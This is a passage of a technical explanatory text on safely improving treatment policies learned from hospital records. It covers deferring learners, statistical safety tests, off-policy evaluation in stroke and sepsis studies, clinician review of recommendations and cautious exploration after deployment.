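Apart from the logarithm, this bound falls in proportion to 1/n. Without a bonus, the best rate that holds in general is 1/√n. With a hundred times as many patients, a 1/√n bound would fall to a tenth of its size and a 1/n bound to about a hundredth.

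The slower rate comes from patients for whom the two treatments are nearly equal. Detecting a difference of τ takes a number of patients proportional to 1/τ², so a difference of 0.01 takes a hundred times as many as a difference of 0.1. Earlier proofs of the fast rate avoided this problem by assuming a *margin*, meaning that the treatments differ by at least a fixed amount h for every patient.

The bonus replaces this assumption. The learner can abstain when the treatments are close, earning more than either would give, and can soon tell from the data which is better when they are far apart. Sawarni and colleagues call the bonus, p, a "synthetic" margin. It appears in the denominator of the bound, where a real margin would normally be, so halving it doubles the bound.

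If a real margin exists, the method sets p to h/2, so that abstaining never beats the better treatment. It then uses a third part of the data to choose treatments for the patients on whom the learner abstained. This gives the fast rate without a bonus in the final score. The allowed policies don't have to include the best possible one, but the method needs either a limit on how widely those policies can disagree or a good estimate of the treatment effects.

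Without a real margin, the fast rate depends on counting the bonus as if it were a benefit to patients. When Sawarni and colleagues remove the bonus and replace each abstention with a coin toss, they prove only the 1/√n rate. The bound can also be very large. For the hospital with p = 0.05, the expression is about 138, although a success rate cannot fall by more than 1. Most of that comes from κ², because so few patients in B received treatment 2.

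The theorem assumes that the doctors' probabilities are known. When they must be estimated, Sawarni and colleagues use a doubly robust estimate, and the bound gains a term based on the product of the errors in the estimated probabilities and the predicted outcomes. If each error is about 0.1, the product is about 0.01. Both versions assume no hidden confounding, so an unrecorded illness would not make the learner abstain.

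A hospital can choose p by asking how much success rates may have changed since it collected the data. Sawarni and colleagues prove that a bonus of p protects against a shift of size 2p. If one treatment has become ten percentage points worse, a policy that gives it to everyone loses ten points, while a coin toss between the treatments loses five. Abstaining is worth five points more in that worst case, so the matching bonus is 0.05.

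### Testing the abstaining policy

To turn this learner into a method for safe policy improvement, Sawarni and colleagues combine it with a test like HCPI's. The program

1. sets aside part of the data for testing;
2. trains an abstaining policy for each of several bonuses, starting with the smallest;
3. fills every abstention with the current policy;
4. calculates a lower bound on each policy's gain from the test data, dividing the allowed error by the number of bonuses;
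5. returns the first policy whose bound is above zero, or keeps the current policy if there is none.

Small bonuses come first because they usually lead to more changes. A larger bonus leads to more abstentions, which reduces the possible gain but removes noisy states from the test.

Suppose the hospital has a third batch of 2,000 records with the same results as the second, and tries the bonuses 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 from the paper's simulations. With five candidates, each test allows a 1% chance of error and the multiplier rises to 2.33. At p = 0, the learner abstains only in B, and the estimated gain is 0.0525. With average outcomes, the lower bound is 0.018, so the hospital adopts this policy.

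With importance weights, the bound would be −0.009. The other bonuses would not help, because they either leave the policy almost unchanged or make the learner abstain everywhere, which gives a gain of exactly zero, so the hospital would keep its current policy. If it had tested only the policy that defers in B and C, that policy would have passed, even with importance weights. Trying more bonuses gives the hospital more chances to find a good policy but makes each test stricter.

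Sawarni and colleagues compared the procedure with two versions of HCPI and with plain maximisation, which picks the policy with the highest estimated value and never abstains. Under all the methods, a new policy had to pass a test before it could replace the current one. The simulations varied the noise in the outcomes and the gap between the current policy and the best one, with 100 runs for each setting and more than 2,000 in total.

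With 1,000 or more records, the abstaining method found an improvement most often and had the largest average gain. It adopted a worse policy in at most 5% of runs, as intended. With 500 or fewer records, plain maximisation did better, probably because the abstaining method must divide its training data again and correct its test for five bonuses, while plain maximisation tests a single candidate at the full 5%.

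This limitation is important because a hospital would most want a method that can decline when samples are small. The mandatory test removed many of the policies that looked good only by chance, which may explain why plain maximisation did well on small samples. The results provide little evidence about plain maximisation without a test.

All of this evidence comes from simulated data. The method handles two treatments and one decision per patient, and Sawarni and colleagues leave continuous doses to future work. They also have no efficient way to run the algorithm with common kinds of policy, such as decision trees, because the algorithm has to compare all the near-optimal policies.

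### When patients face several decisions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and researchers often use it to test treatment policies. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes a version in which the policy decides every four hours how much fluid to give and how much of a drug that raises blood pressure. The policy makes twelve decisions for a patient followed for two days.

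With importance weighting, the program multiplies the weights for all twelve decisions. If the new policy always prescribes one action, a record counts only if the doctors took that action every time. The table shows how many of 2,000 records would remain.

| Chance that the doctors' action matches | Records left after one decision | Records left after twelve | Weight of each after twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
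| 90% | 1,800 | 565 | 3.5 |
| 70% | 1,400 | 28 | 72 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0 or 1 | 4,096 |

Deferring helps here because the weight for a deferred decision is exactly one. Suppose the policy defers at ten of the twelve decisions and has a 50% chance of matching the doctors at each of the other two. About 500 records remain, each with a weight of four. A policy that makes few changes is therefore much easier to test than one that prescribes a treatment every four hours.

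Even with only two decisions per patient, importance weighting can be too imprecise to use if some treatments are rare. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied 44,894 stroke patients from 20 Korean hospitals. The policy chose among six drug strategies, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. Doctors used the most common strategy for 58.9% of patients and the rarest for 1.7%. Importance weighting had an *effective sample size* of 0.21%, so its estimates were about as precise as an average over 94 patients. Rhee's minimum for using the method is 10%.

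The usual alternative is to estimate values with a model. The simplest way is to use the values the learner calculated during training, but these are often inflated. At the hospital, the learner's estimate of the best-average policy's gain was 0.096, whereas the estimate from fresh data was 0.038. In the stroke study, across about 450 training runs, the learners' own estimates were 5 to 131 times as high as those from a separate evaluation model.

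That separate model came from *fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), which holds the new policy fixed and trains a model to predict the return from each state and action. For every logged decision, FQE adds the reward to the model's discounted estimate for the action the new policy would take next. It then fits the model to these sums and repeats. Because FQE doesn't pick the action with the highest estimate, it avoids one source of overestimation. It still needs held-out data, since a model fitted to the original ten patients in B would again predict a success rate of 80%.

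FQE can also produce an estimate for treatments that hardly any similar patient received, with no sign that it is extrapolating. With importance weighting, a small effective sample size at least reveals the problem.

### An apparent improvement in stroke care

Rhee used FQE to estimate how much a learned policy would improve on the doctors' choices. The reward was based on patients' disability, scored from 0 to 6. Rhee treated a one-point difference, which is 0.167 in the table, as the smallest that matters to patients.

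| Outcome used as the reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability after three months | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| Same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Disability after three months, minus predicted disability | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Same, with a penalty for unexpected early deterioration | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| Disability after one year | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
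| Disability after one year, minus predicted disability | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

A hospital that accepted any policy whose gain had a lower bound above zero would have adopted the new policy in three of the six cases. In the other three, the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero after Rhee subtracted the outcome that a model predicted using the patient's condition before treatment.

Rhee's explanation is that disability after a stroke largely reflects how severe the stroke was. Sicker patients get different treatments and have worse outcomes, and in the evaluation this pattern can look like an effect of treatment.

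A prediction based only on a patient's condition before treatment is the same whatever the policy does, so subtracting it from the reward should lower the values of the new and current policies equally and leave the true gain unchanged. If the estimated gain shrinks anyway, FQE probably had not fully separated severity from treatment. Part of the drop may also have other causes, because Rhee retrained the policy for each reward and the adjusted three-month reward left out the original's extra terms for death and good recovery.

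The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the calculation treats the fifteen runs as independent even though they use overlapping sets of patients. On the other hand, Rhee estimates that the adjustment may have removed up to 27% of a real benefit. This would not change the practical conclusion, because even the largest estimate in the table is only 8% of the difference that matters to patients.

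Rhee also calculated an *E-value*, which measures how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to explain a result away. The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37. The calculation divided the gain by its standard error, so even a tiny gain can have a high E-value if the estimate is precise. The high value therefore doesn't establish that only extreme hidden confounding could explain the gain, and it doesn't rule out an error in the evaluation model.

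### Evidence from sepsis

*Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation runs on a public sepsis dataset. The algorithms' ranking depended heavily on the evaluation measure and on how the researchers had defined states, actions and rewards. A random policy sometimes scored higher than the trained ones. A hospital that tries several measures and reports the most favourable one is again choosing by luck, even if each calculation uses held-out data.

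Another option is to test the policy on simulated patients. *EHR-MPC* (2026) does this with a model trained on hospital records. The simulation avoids large importance weights, but its results depend on how well the model predicts patients' responses to treatment. *EHR-MPC* argues that neither method is sufficient alone and that agreement between them is stronger evidence. However, agreement cannot rule out an error that both methods take from the same records, such as one caused by hidden confounding.

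*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes such a gap in the records. Guidelines call for more of the blood-pressure drug when a patient's pressure stays too low. But doctors also withdraw the drug when a dying patient moves to comfort care, and the records don't show why. A program trained to imitate those records may withdraw the drug from very sick patients who could still recover. If the test measures how closely the program matches the doctors' doses, that mistake can improve its score.

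Deferring avoids this risk only if real doctors, who know which patients are receiving comfort care, make the deferred decisions once the policy is in use.

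## Expert review of the proposed changes before deployment

Doctors may know things that the records leave out, such as which patients are receiving comfort care. This knowledge can expose errors that a held-out test misses, but only if doctors can review every proposed change. Sharma and colleagues argue that a learner that mostly defers makes this possible, because a doctor can review its few actions much faster than those of other methods. They do not report testing this with doctors.

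### How much is left to review

Sharma and colleagues use the example of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, covering stays with at least seven readings below 65 mmHg in the first 72 hours. The 16 actions combine four levels of intravenous fluid with four levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They trained on 500 stays, validated on another 500 and evaluated on 1,000 more. With N∧ = 50 and r = 10, DPRL-C deferred more than 95% of the time and was the only method with an estimated value above the doctors'.

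That estimate relies on two models fitted to the records, one for the doctors' action probabilities and one for the new policy's values. Errors in either can affect the result even where the program defers. The doubly robust estimate compares the predicted value of each logged action with the average predicted value under the new policy, and where the program defers, that average uses the modeled probabilities of the doctors' actions. If those probabilities are slightly wrong, a policy that always defers may score above or below the doctors although it changes nothing. A hospital can check for this by scoring such a policy with the same estimator. Sharma and colleagues do not report this check.

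Anyone repeating the study also has to find out which data it used. The main text names MIMIC-III, a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but the appendix cites the 2023 paper on its successor, MIMIC-IV.

The 1,000 evaluation stays contain 58,033 decisions. If the 95% deferral rate holds there, reviewers would still have up to about 2,900 recommendations to read, which would take almost 100 hours at two minutes each.

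A program that defers on most decisions can still make a recommendation for most patients. The average stay has about 58 decisions. If each had an independent 5% chance of a recommendation, 95% of stays of that length would include at least one. If the recommendations cluster in a few stays, the share would be much lower. A hospital should therefore count how many patients receive a recommendation, as well as how many decisions do.

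Many of the 2,900 may not be changes, because DPRL sometimes recommends what doctors already do. Zhang and colleagues studied a similar group of patients, whose doctors gave no treatment in 83% of the hours. DPRL-C doesn't remove recommendations that match usual practice or group the rest, so the hospital should do both before asking anyone to review the output.

### Grouping similar decisions

The 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues shows how grouping can work. They took 15,653 first intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, each with at least three blood pressure readings below 65 mmHg, and used three quarters of them for training. They described each hour with 123 variables and allowed four actions: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both. Blood pressure was below 65 mmHg in 102,844 of the training hours, which they reduced to 19 regions.

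The program measures how similar two patients are by

exp( −Σᵢ wᵢ² · (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² )

where xᵢ and xᵢ′ are their values for variable i. It learns the weights wᵢ by trying to predict the doctors' treatment, so variables that influence the doctors' choice tend to count for more. Two patients are neighbours if the result is at least 0.95. The program picks out the time points where doctors often treated neighbours differently and sorts them into regions.

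The method splits a region further if the average of any standardized variable differs by more than one standard deviation between patients on different treatments. The aim is to leave only regions where the best choice is unclear. This limit is loose, because patients on vasopressors could be almost a standard deviation sicker than the others without causing a split.

Zhang and colleagues had the program choose a treatment for each region under three rewards, based on blood pressure, the risk of death, and survival after 30 days.

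Clinicians could inspect the result in a few figures. One showed the recommendations for all 19 regions next to current practice. Others showed the average measurements in each region, the expected measurements after each treatment, and the regions patients moved to next. Zhang and colleagues discuss several regions where the program and the doctors disagreed.

| Region | Doctors' usual choice | Program's choice | Comment |
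|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Vasopressors, with or without fluids | No treatment, under two of the three rewards | Blood pressure was only slightly low and most other readings were unremarkable, so waiting may be reasonable |
| 6 | Vasopressors, with or without fluids | Both | Patients had already received a lot of both, and more fluid could enter their lungs |
| 7 | Mostly vasopressors alone | Both | Patients had already received high vasopressor doses |
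| 17 and 18 | Divided | No treatment, under two of the three rewards | These were the sickest patients, and treatment may have seemed useless because most outcomes were poor |

A doctor can read this table in a few minutes and see that regions 6, 7, 17 and 18 need further investigation. However, the figure with the average measurements combines all the patients in a region. Separate averages for each treatment would be more useful, because a reviewer could then see whether the patients on vasopressors had been sicker to begin with.

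Clinicians' feedback also led Zhang and colleagues to add variables to the method and focus it on hours with blood pressure below 65 mmHg. The estimated gain of the policy trained on survival rose from 0.15 in an earlier version to 0.37. If both versions were tested on the same patients, part of this increase may come from adjusting the method to those patients.

The records often did not show why the doctors had disagreed with the program. Zhang and colleagues read the progress notes of 50 such patients and found general plans, such as reducing vasopressors as tolerated, but no reasons for specific actions.

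Grouping also means that a reviewer approves many decisions at once. Suppose 5% of the recommendations in a group are unsuitable. A doctor who reads 20 randomly chosen cases has a 36% chance of seeing none of the unsuitable ones, and would need to read 59 to lower that chance to 5%.

### Policies that doctors can read

Another option is to build a policy that is easy to read from the start. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) fits a decision tree that predicts which treatment doctors will choose. Each leaf, or end point, of the tree groups patients whom doctors tend to treat alike. The simplest version of the policy gives every patient the most common treatment in their leaf. Another version takes the k most common treatments in the leaf and chooses the one with the best average outcome there.

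One example from Matsson and colleagues is rheumatoid arthritis, with 1,565 patients and eight classes of treatment. Patients often stay on the same drug for a long time, and a single decision tree mostly learned to predict that they would. The researchers therefore used one tree to predict whether a patient would switch and another to predict the new drug. For both arthritis and sepsis, their policies had a higher estimated value than current practice on average. The value estimates for policies from offline reinforcement learning were much noisier.

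A policy can be easy to read and still perform poorly. In the hospital example, the most common treatment is treatment 1 in states A, B and D, with a tie in C. Giving everyone the most common treatment would lower the success rate from 0.623 to about 0.61, because patients in A would no longer get the better treatment. With k = 2, the outcome-based version would choose the treatment with the best average in each state, including treatment 2 in B, based on ten patients. Limiting the choice to common treatments therefore does not remove the need for a count threshold.

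Language models can add an explanation to each recommendation. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose doses that doctors would be likely to choose. A separate value model ranks several of these proposals, and the program returns the highest-ranked one. Another language model writes a rationale only after this selection.

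This order stops a persuasive rationale from influencing the choice of treatment, but it also means the rationale may not explain that choice. The second model's rationale may mention low blood pressure or rising lactate when the value model scored the dose highly for some other reason. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a plausible explanation written afterwards is no evidence of what caused a decision. Reviewers can use the rationale to find relevant measurements quickly, but they still need the patient counts and outcomes.

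### The records behind an estimate

Doctors can also review the data. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for records that have an unusually large effect on a policy's estimated value. They define the influence of record j as

|v̂₋ⱼ − v̂| / |v̂|

where v̂ is the estimate from all the records and v̂₋ⱼ is the estimate without record j. A doctor then examines every record with an influence above 5%. Gottesman and colleagues derived formulas that give the exact result without refitting the model once for every record.

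When several consecutive records lead to the same unusual outcome, removing any one of them may have the same effect, so the doctor needs to see only one. If an influential record leads to a situation where no similar patient received the treatment that the new policy prescribes, the data are insufficient to evaluate that policy, and the program can report this without a doctor's help.

Gottesman and colleagues tried the method on 346 MIMIC-III stays of patients with low blood pressure. The policy they evaluated gave each patient the most common treatment among 50 similar cases. The program flagged six of 6,863 records, and they reviewed those six with an intensive-care specialist.

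One record had an influence of 29%. The patient's blood pressure had apparently dropped sharply, but nobody had treated it. The patient was alert, urine output was normal, and blood pressure was stable before and afterwards, so the specialist concluded that the reading was an error or a brief, unimportant drop. In another case, a patient deteriorated suddenly but received treatment only in the next time step, which the specialist attributed to a wrong time stamp. After Gottesman and colleagues corrected these errors, the program no longer flagged either record.

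Correcting only the flagged records may introduce bias. Reviewers who know that a correction will raise the policy's estimated value may be tempted to accept weak evidence of an error. They should judge each record before learning whether correcting it would raise or lower the estimate.

The method also works best for isolated errors. Hidden confounding across hundreds of patients could distort the whole estimate even if no single record had much influence. The choice of estimator also affects which records are flagged. In a cancer simulation, three kinds of importance weighting produced different lists of the five most influential patients from the same data.

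For a policy with few changes, the 5% limit may also be too high. In the hospital example, removing one of the two failures on treatment 2 in state B raises the estimated value of the best-average policy by only 1.8%, so the program would not flag that patient. But removing the same patient changes the estimated *gain* over current practice by 13%, while removing a failure on treatment 2 in state A changes it by less than 2%. If the program measured influence on the gain, it would direct reviewers to state B, where there is little evidence.

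### Simulated patients

Some errors become visible only when a doctor follows a patient over time. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) compare real hospital stays with what a model predicts would have happened under the new policy. They used 20,090 intensive-care admissions to rebuild the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors every four hours.

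Ji and colleagues considered a case suspicious if the policy recommended a much more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave, or if the model predicted a far better outcome than the patient actually had. They ran five simulations for each selected patient and compared the results with the full clinical notes.

The first patient was recovering well from heart surgery. Doctors most often gave patients in this state 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressors. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor, which could have caused fluid to build up in her lungs. This recommendation came from only six cases in the training data. All six patients survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who received the usual treatment. If both treatments had a 92% survival rate, there would still be a 60% chance that all six patients survived.

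The program had excluded only actions with fewer than five observations, but a threshold of 50 would have prevented the recommendation. Ji and colleagues found other cases like it when they examined the 100 states where the policy's chosen action was rarest. Doctors had taken that action an average of 6.4 times per state. In 99 of these states, they usually gave no vasopressors, but the policy recommended them in 87.

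The second patient died of lung cancer and pneumonia. He survived in all five simulations, with few fluids and vasopressors and no treatment for the cancer. The model's description of a patient did not include the diagnosis.

The simulations also ended suspiciously early, sometimes within four hours, because of how the data were prepared. The records stopped after 20 time steps, and the program then added an immediate jump to the patient's eventual survival or death. The model learned from this that a critically ill patient might leave intensive care at any moment. In 53% of the simulated stays that ended in survival, the patient was still on vasopressors at discharge, versus 5% of comparable real stays.

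Ji and colleagues deliberately chose two patients who were extreme cases, so only the counts across the whole dataset showed how common the problems were. A doctor's objection to one case can prompt a search of the whole dataset for the same problem.

DPRL-C does not learn how a patient's condition changes from one step to the next, so hospitals that use it would have to build a separate model to apply this method. An implausible simulation might then reflect an error in that model instead of a bad recommendation.

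### A review sheet for state A

The hospital's learner proposes only two changes at N∧ = 50, so reviewers can study each one closely. A sheet for the change in state A could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who receives a different treatment | 800 of the 1,000 patients in state A |
| Present practice | Treatment 1 for 80% and treatment 2 for 20% |
| Proposed change | Treatment 2 for everyone |
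| Results in the records | Treatment 1: 480 successes in 800 patients (60%). Treatment 2: 144 in 200 (72%) |
| Estimated effect in state A | 9.6 more successes per 100 patients (95% interval: 3.9 to 15.3) |
| Held-out data | Same success rates in a second set of records |
| Why doctors may have chosen differently | Side effects, frailty, other illnesses, supply, personal habit; reviewers add to this list |
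| Hidden influence needed to undermine the evidence | An unrecorded fact that moves the chance of getting treatment 2 between 15% and 26% |
| Possible individual harm | Treatment 2 fails in 28% of patients; treatment 1 might have helped some of them |
| Verdict | Ready for a trial without effect on care, if reviewers find no strong hidden reason for the doctors' choices |

Reviewers should fill in the doctors' possible reasons before they see the estimated effect. Someone who already knows that treatment 2 looks 12 percentage points better may not try as hard to think of reasons doctors avoided it. The sheet should also list average age, severity and other recorded facts for each treatment.

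The reviewers might want to accept the change but exclude frail patients. The learner's guarantee still holds if they reject the change for everyone in state A, but it does not cover applying the change to only some of those patients. The 72% success rate is an average over everyone who received treatment 2, and if most of the benefit went to frail patients, the others might gain nothing. The hospital should start recording frailty and estimate success rates for the two groups separately.

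For the change in state D, reviewers should ask the doctors whether the 40 patients on treatment 2 could not tolerate treatment 1. If so, the hospital should reject the change.

### What reviewers can and cannot judge

Doctors are good at noticing an implausible dose, a missing diagnosis or a measurement that does not fit the rest of a patient's record, but they are unlikely to notice a small average harm. Suppose treatment 2 lowered the success rate in state A from 62% to 60%. A doctor who treated 50 such patients would see, on average, 20 failures instead of 19. A trial would need about 9,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

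Reviewers can also reject a good change because it is unfamiliar. In region 2, the program recommended waiting where doctors usually gave vasopressors. A reviewer with the same habits might call this a mistake, but Zhang and colleagues thought it could be reasonable. The doctors' experience comes from the practice the program is meant to improve, so a surprising recommendation needs an explanation before anyone dismisses it.

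There is little evidence here on whether different reviewers would reach the same verdict. Gottesman and colleagues worked with one intensive-care specialist. Ji and colleagues report a single interpretation of each patient, and Zhang and colleagues do not state in the main text how many clinicians they consulted. None of the three studies reports a measure of agreement between reviewers.

A hospital can measure how consistent its reviews are by having two doctors review each proposal independently, but a high rate of agreement may be due to chance. If each doctor approves 90% of proposals at random, they will still agree on 82% of them on average. The hospital should look at how often both doctors reject a proposal when at least one of them does.

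Another risk is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a program's output too readily, which Zhao points out can cause harm even when the program is accurate on its own. The three studies of review methods do not test for this. A hospital could do so by telling reviewers that the set will contain some deliberate errors, then mixing in a few proposals with the recommendation reversed. A doctor who approves most of the reversed proposals provides little protection. The hospital must remove these proposals before it puts the policy to any use.

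### Stages of evidence before clinical use

Zhao arranges the evidence for a treatment policy in six stages:

1. showing that the states, actions and rewards make clinical sense;
2. checking whether the records can support the comparison;
3. estimating the policy's value;
4. testing how well the result holds up under other assumptions;
5. studying the policy prospectively, with new patients;
6. monitoring it in use.

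Expert review belongs in the first two stages as well as after training. The missing cancer diagnosis, the artificial discharges and the wrong time stamp all came from the data or from how researchers set up the task. Doctors who find such problems after training can still prevent harm, but the hospital then has to train a new policy. It also needs fresh test data if the review used the old test records, as happened in the study by Gottesman and colleagues.

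Zhao also proposes an "evidence card" that lists the highest stage a policy has reached, who makes the final decision, and what share of the policy's decisions have too little support in the data. By this standard, the good result in the hypotension study is retrospective evidence. The six stages come from a narrative review of earlier work, and Zhao does not test whether hospitals that follow them make better decisions.

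The usual first step with new patients is a *silent trial*, in which the program makes recommendations that the treating doctors do not see. The trial can reveal, for example, that a laboratory result arrives too late for the program to use. The hospital can also ask doctors for their reasons while they still remember them. Of the next 200 patients in state A, about 160 would receive treatment 1 although the program recommends treatment 2. If the doctors who chose treatment 1 repeatedly mention a factor missing from the records, the reviewers can reconsider the change.

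A silent trial cannot show how those 160 patients would have fared on treatment 2, because they never receive it. Finding that out requires a controlled study in which some patients' treatment changes.

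## Deferral after deployment

In the guarantee for DPRL, deferred decisions add no loss in performance. That holds only if the doctors who make those decisions still treat patients as they did when the logs were recorded, with the same skills, information and time.

Deployment can change who treats the deferred patients and what they know about them. At N∧ = 50, the program prescribes a treatment in states A and D, which account for 82% of patients, and leaves B and C to the doctors. The hospital may then employ fewer senior doctors, so that someone less experienced handles the deferred patients. When a patient returns after a first treatment chosen by the program, a doctor may have to take over without having seen the patient's condition at the time of that treatment.

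Handing control to a human can itself cause errors. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) note that switching between human and machine adds to people's mental load, and that their decisions may get worse in ways that past data do not show. In one of their driving simulations, the simulated human driver overlooks other cars when taking over. A system trained without these lapses handed over control just before a car appeared, while one trained with them learned to keep control. Because the drivers were simulated, the test shows what such lapses can do but not how often people have them.

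Small losses on deferred decisions matter most for a program that rarely acts. If it defers on 95% of decisions and each of those becomes one percentage point worse, the other 5% must improve by 19 points on average to break even.

### Silence as advice

In state B, DEFER means that treatment 2 looks promising but has too few recorded patients to judge. A doctor may instead conclude that the program found no reason to change anything, and stop using treatment 2 altogether. If the program shows nothing when it defers, the doctor can't tell deferral from agreement or a software fault. Showing the records ("8 of 10 recovered on treatment 2, too few to judge") removes that confusion, but may persuade doctors to use treatment 2 more. Either change would mean that doctors no longer choose treatments as they did when the logs were recorded.

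A silent trial helps check for both problems. Sharma and colleagues suggest using one to observe the current policy. If doctors' choices or results in B differ between the logs and the silent trial, something changed before the program had any influence. The trial cannot show how doctors react to DEFER, because they never see it, but it provides a baseline for measuring that reaction after launch. The hospital should switch the display on in some wards while others stay silent, so it doesn't mistake a seasonal change for an effect of the program.

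A problem will show up in treatment choices sooner than in outcomes. With 300 patients in B before launch and 300 after, the difference in success rates has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a fall from 51% to 45% would usually go unnoticed. But if doctors still gave treatment 2 to one patient in thirty, the chance that none of 300 patients received it would be below one in 10,000. Zhao recommends monitoring outcomes, which actions people take and how often they override the program, and warns that users may learn to anticipate the system.

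### What the hospital stops learning

While the hospital defers, it depends on the evidence its current practice produces. In state C, where doctors use both treatments equally, about 40 more visits would bring each treatment to fifty patients. In state B, only 10 of 300 patients received treatment 2, so reaching fifty at that rate would take 1,500 visits in total, or 1,200 more. The hospital would have to treat about 8,000 more patients across all four states to get those 1,200 visits. If doctors took DEFER as advice against treatment 2 and used it for only 1% of patients in B, reaching fifty would take 4,000 more visits there.

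Where the program acts, the hospital stops getting evidence about the treatments it no longer gives. Once everyone in state A gets treatment 2, the hospital can't learn whether a better dose has since made treatment 1 the better choice there. If the hospital retrains DPRL on the new records alone, treatment 2 is the only treatment in A, so its estimate equals the state's average and it passes both of DPRL's conditions however badly it performs. In state D, treatment 2 stays at forty patients permanently, whereas under the old practice it would have reached fifty after about 160 more visits.

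Deploying a single policy also affects later safety tests. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) observe in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* that data from one policy give more precise importance-weighted estimates for policies similar to it. Similar policies therefore pass a safety test more easily, and each round of deployment favours candidates that resemble the previously deployed policy.

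### Does deferral protect poor practice?

Critics can object that deferral keeps a poor treatment in place for lack of evidence, and then prevents the hospital from collecting that evidence. If treatment 2 really succeeds 80% of the time in B and treatment 1 only 50%, waiting for 1,200 more visits means about 350 failures that the hospital could have avoided. Calling current practice the safe choice does not answer this objection, since "safe" here only means no worse than now.

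It is better to treat the deferred states as candidates for a randomised trial. In state B, a trial with about 40 patients on each treatment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 80%. It would need 80 patients instead of 1,200 visits, and random assignment would also remove hidden confounding. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would take about 390 patients on each treatment, more than twice as many as the hospital sees in state B while treating 2,000 patients.

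The hospital can also explore while limiting the possible loss. Suppose it is willing to let its overall success rate fall by at most one percentage point. Over the next 2,000 patients, it could give treatment 2 to 40 randomly chosen patients in B who would otherwise get treatment 1. Even if treatment 2 failed for all 40, the hospital would expect to lose 20 successes, or one point. Together with the ten patients who would get treatment 2 anyway and the ten already in the records, it would have sixty treatment 2 cases in B, enough to pass the threshold. However, patients in B bear all the risk, and their success rate could fall by almost seven points.

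*Conservative bandit* algorithms apply such a floor continuously. They try an uncertain action only when the total reward so far would stay above a set share of what the current policy would have earned, even if the attempt failed. With a floor of 99%, the hospital could make one such attempt in B for about every 82 patients it treats. Halving the permitted loss would halve the rate of attempts. Gains elsewhere allow more attempts. By the cautious estimate given earlier, treatment 2 adds at least 31 successes per 1,000 patients in A, enough to offset about 60 attempts in B even if they all failed. The hospital as a whole would then do no worse than before, although patients in B could do worse.

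### Exploring with several safe policies

Cohen and colleagues explore by deploying several policies that have each passed a safety test. Their program

1. divides new patients or trials equally among the policies now in use;
2. uses a fifth of the resulting data for training and the rest for testing;
3. trains one candidate on all the training data and others on random resamples of it;
4. tests every candidate with importance weights against a floor based on past performance;
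5. deploys all the candidates that pass, or keeps the present set if none does.

An equal division is provably the best choice in the worst case, when nobody knows which candidates will come next. It makes the precision of the estimates more even across candidates without changing the average variance.

In 50 runs on a 4 × 4 grid world, the method confirmed an optimal policy after 16 rounds on average, compared with 22 for a version that deployed one policy at a time. At 40 trajectories per round, that saved 240. The method succeeded in every run, while the single-policy version failed in five. Total reward over all rounds was 12% higher in the grid world, but only 5% and 3% higher in two standard control tasks. In those tasks, every candidate was 90% the old policy, because candidates that differed more from it took many more rounds. The share of policies wrongly declared safe stayed well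 below 5% throughout.

The approach needs several good policies that differ from each other, and Cohen and colleagues expect little benefit where these are scarce. It may also explore more than a hospital would like. Suppose one policy changes treatment only in A and another changes it in both A and B. The gain in A can be enough for the second policy to pass the test, and if both policies passed, half the patients in B would get treatment 2.

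None of this supplies the missing evidence on treatment 1 in state A. To collect it, the hospital could keep a random 5% of patients in that state on treatment 1. This would reduce the estimated gain in A from 9.6 to 9.0 points and provide about fifty new outcomes for every 2,000 patients treated.

### Repeated updates

The tests described so far limit the loss from a single change of policy. When a hospital updates regularly, each accepted policy becomes the new current policy, and the next candidate is compared only with that one. With an allowance of ζ = 0.02 per update, ten updates could each meet the criterion and together lower the success rate from 62.3% to 42.3%.

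The error probabilities also accumulate. Over ten independent rounds at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one falls short by more than its allowance can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%, so the hospital cannot claim 95% confidence for the whole series. One such failure does not necessarily leave the hospital worse off than when it started, because other rounds may have brought larger gains.

Cohen and colleagues' method also applies δ to each round. The grid world took 16 rounds on average, so the chance of at least one unsafe policy could be as high as 56%, although the measured error rates were much lower.

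To keep the total risk at 5% over ten rounds, the hospital can allow a 0.5% risk in each round. The multiplier in the test then rises from 1.645 to 2.58, and the hospital needs about 1.9 times as many test records to have the same chance of detecting a given gain. In the earlier test, the policy that changes only A and D would still pass if the hospital used average outcomes, because the lower bound would be 0.013. With importance weights, the bound would drop from 0.007 to −0.017, and the hospital would reject the policy. The hospital could also update less often, so that more records build up between rounds for the stricter tests.

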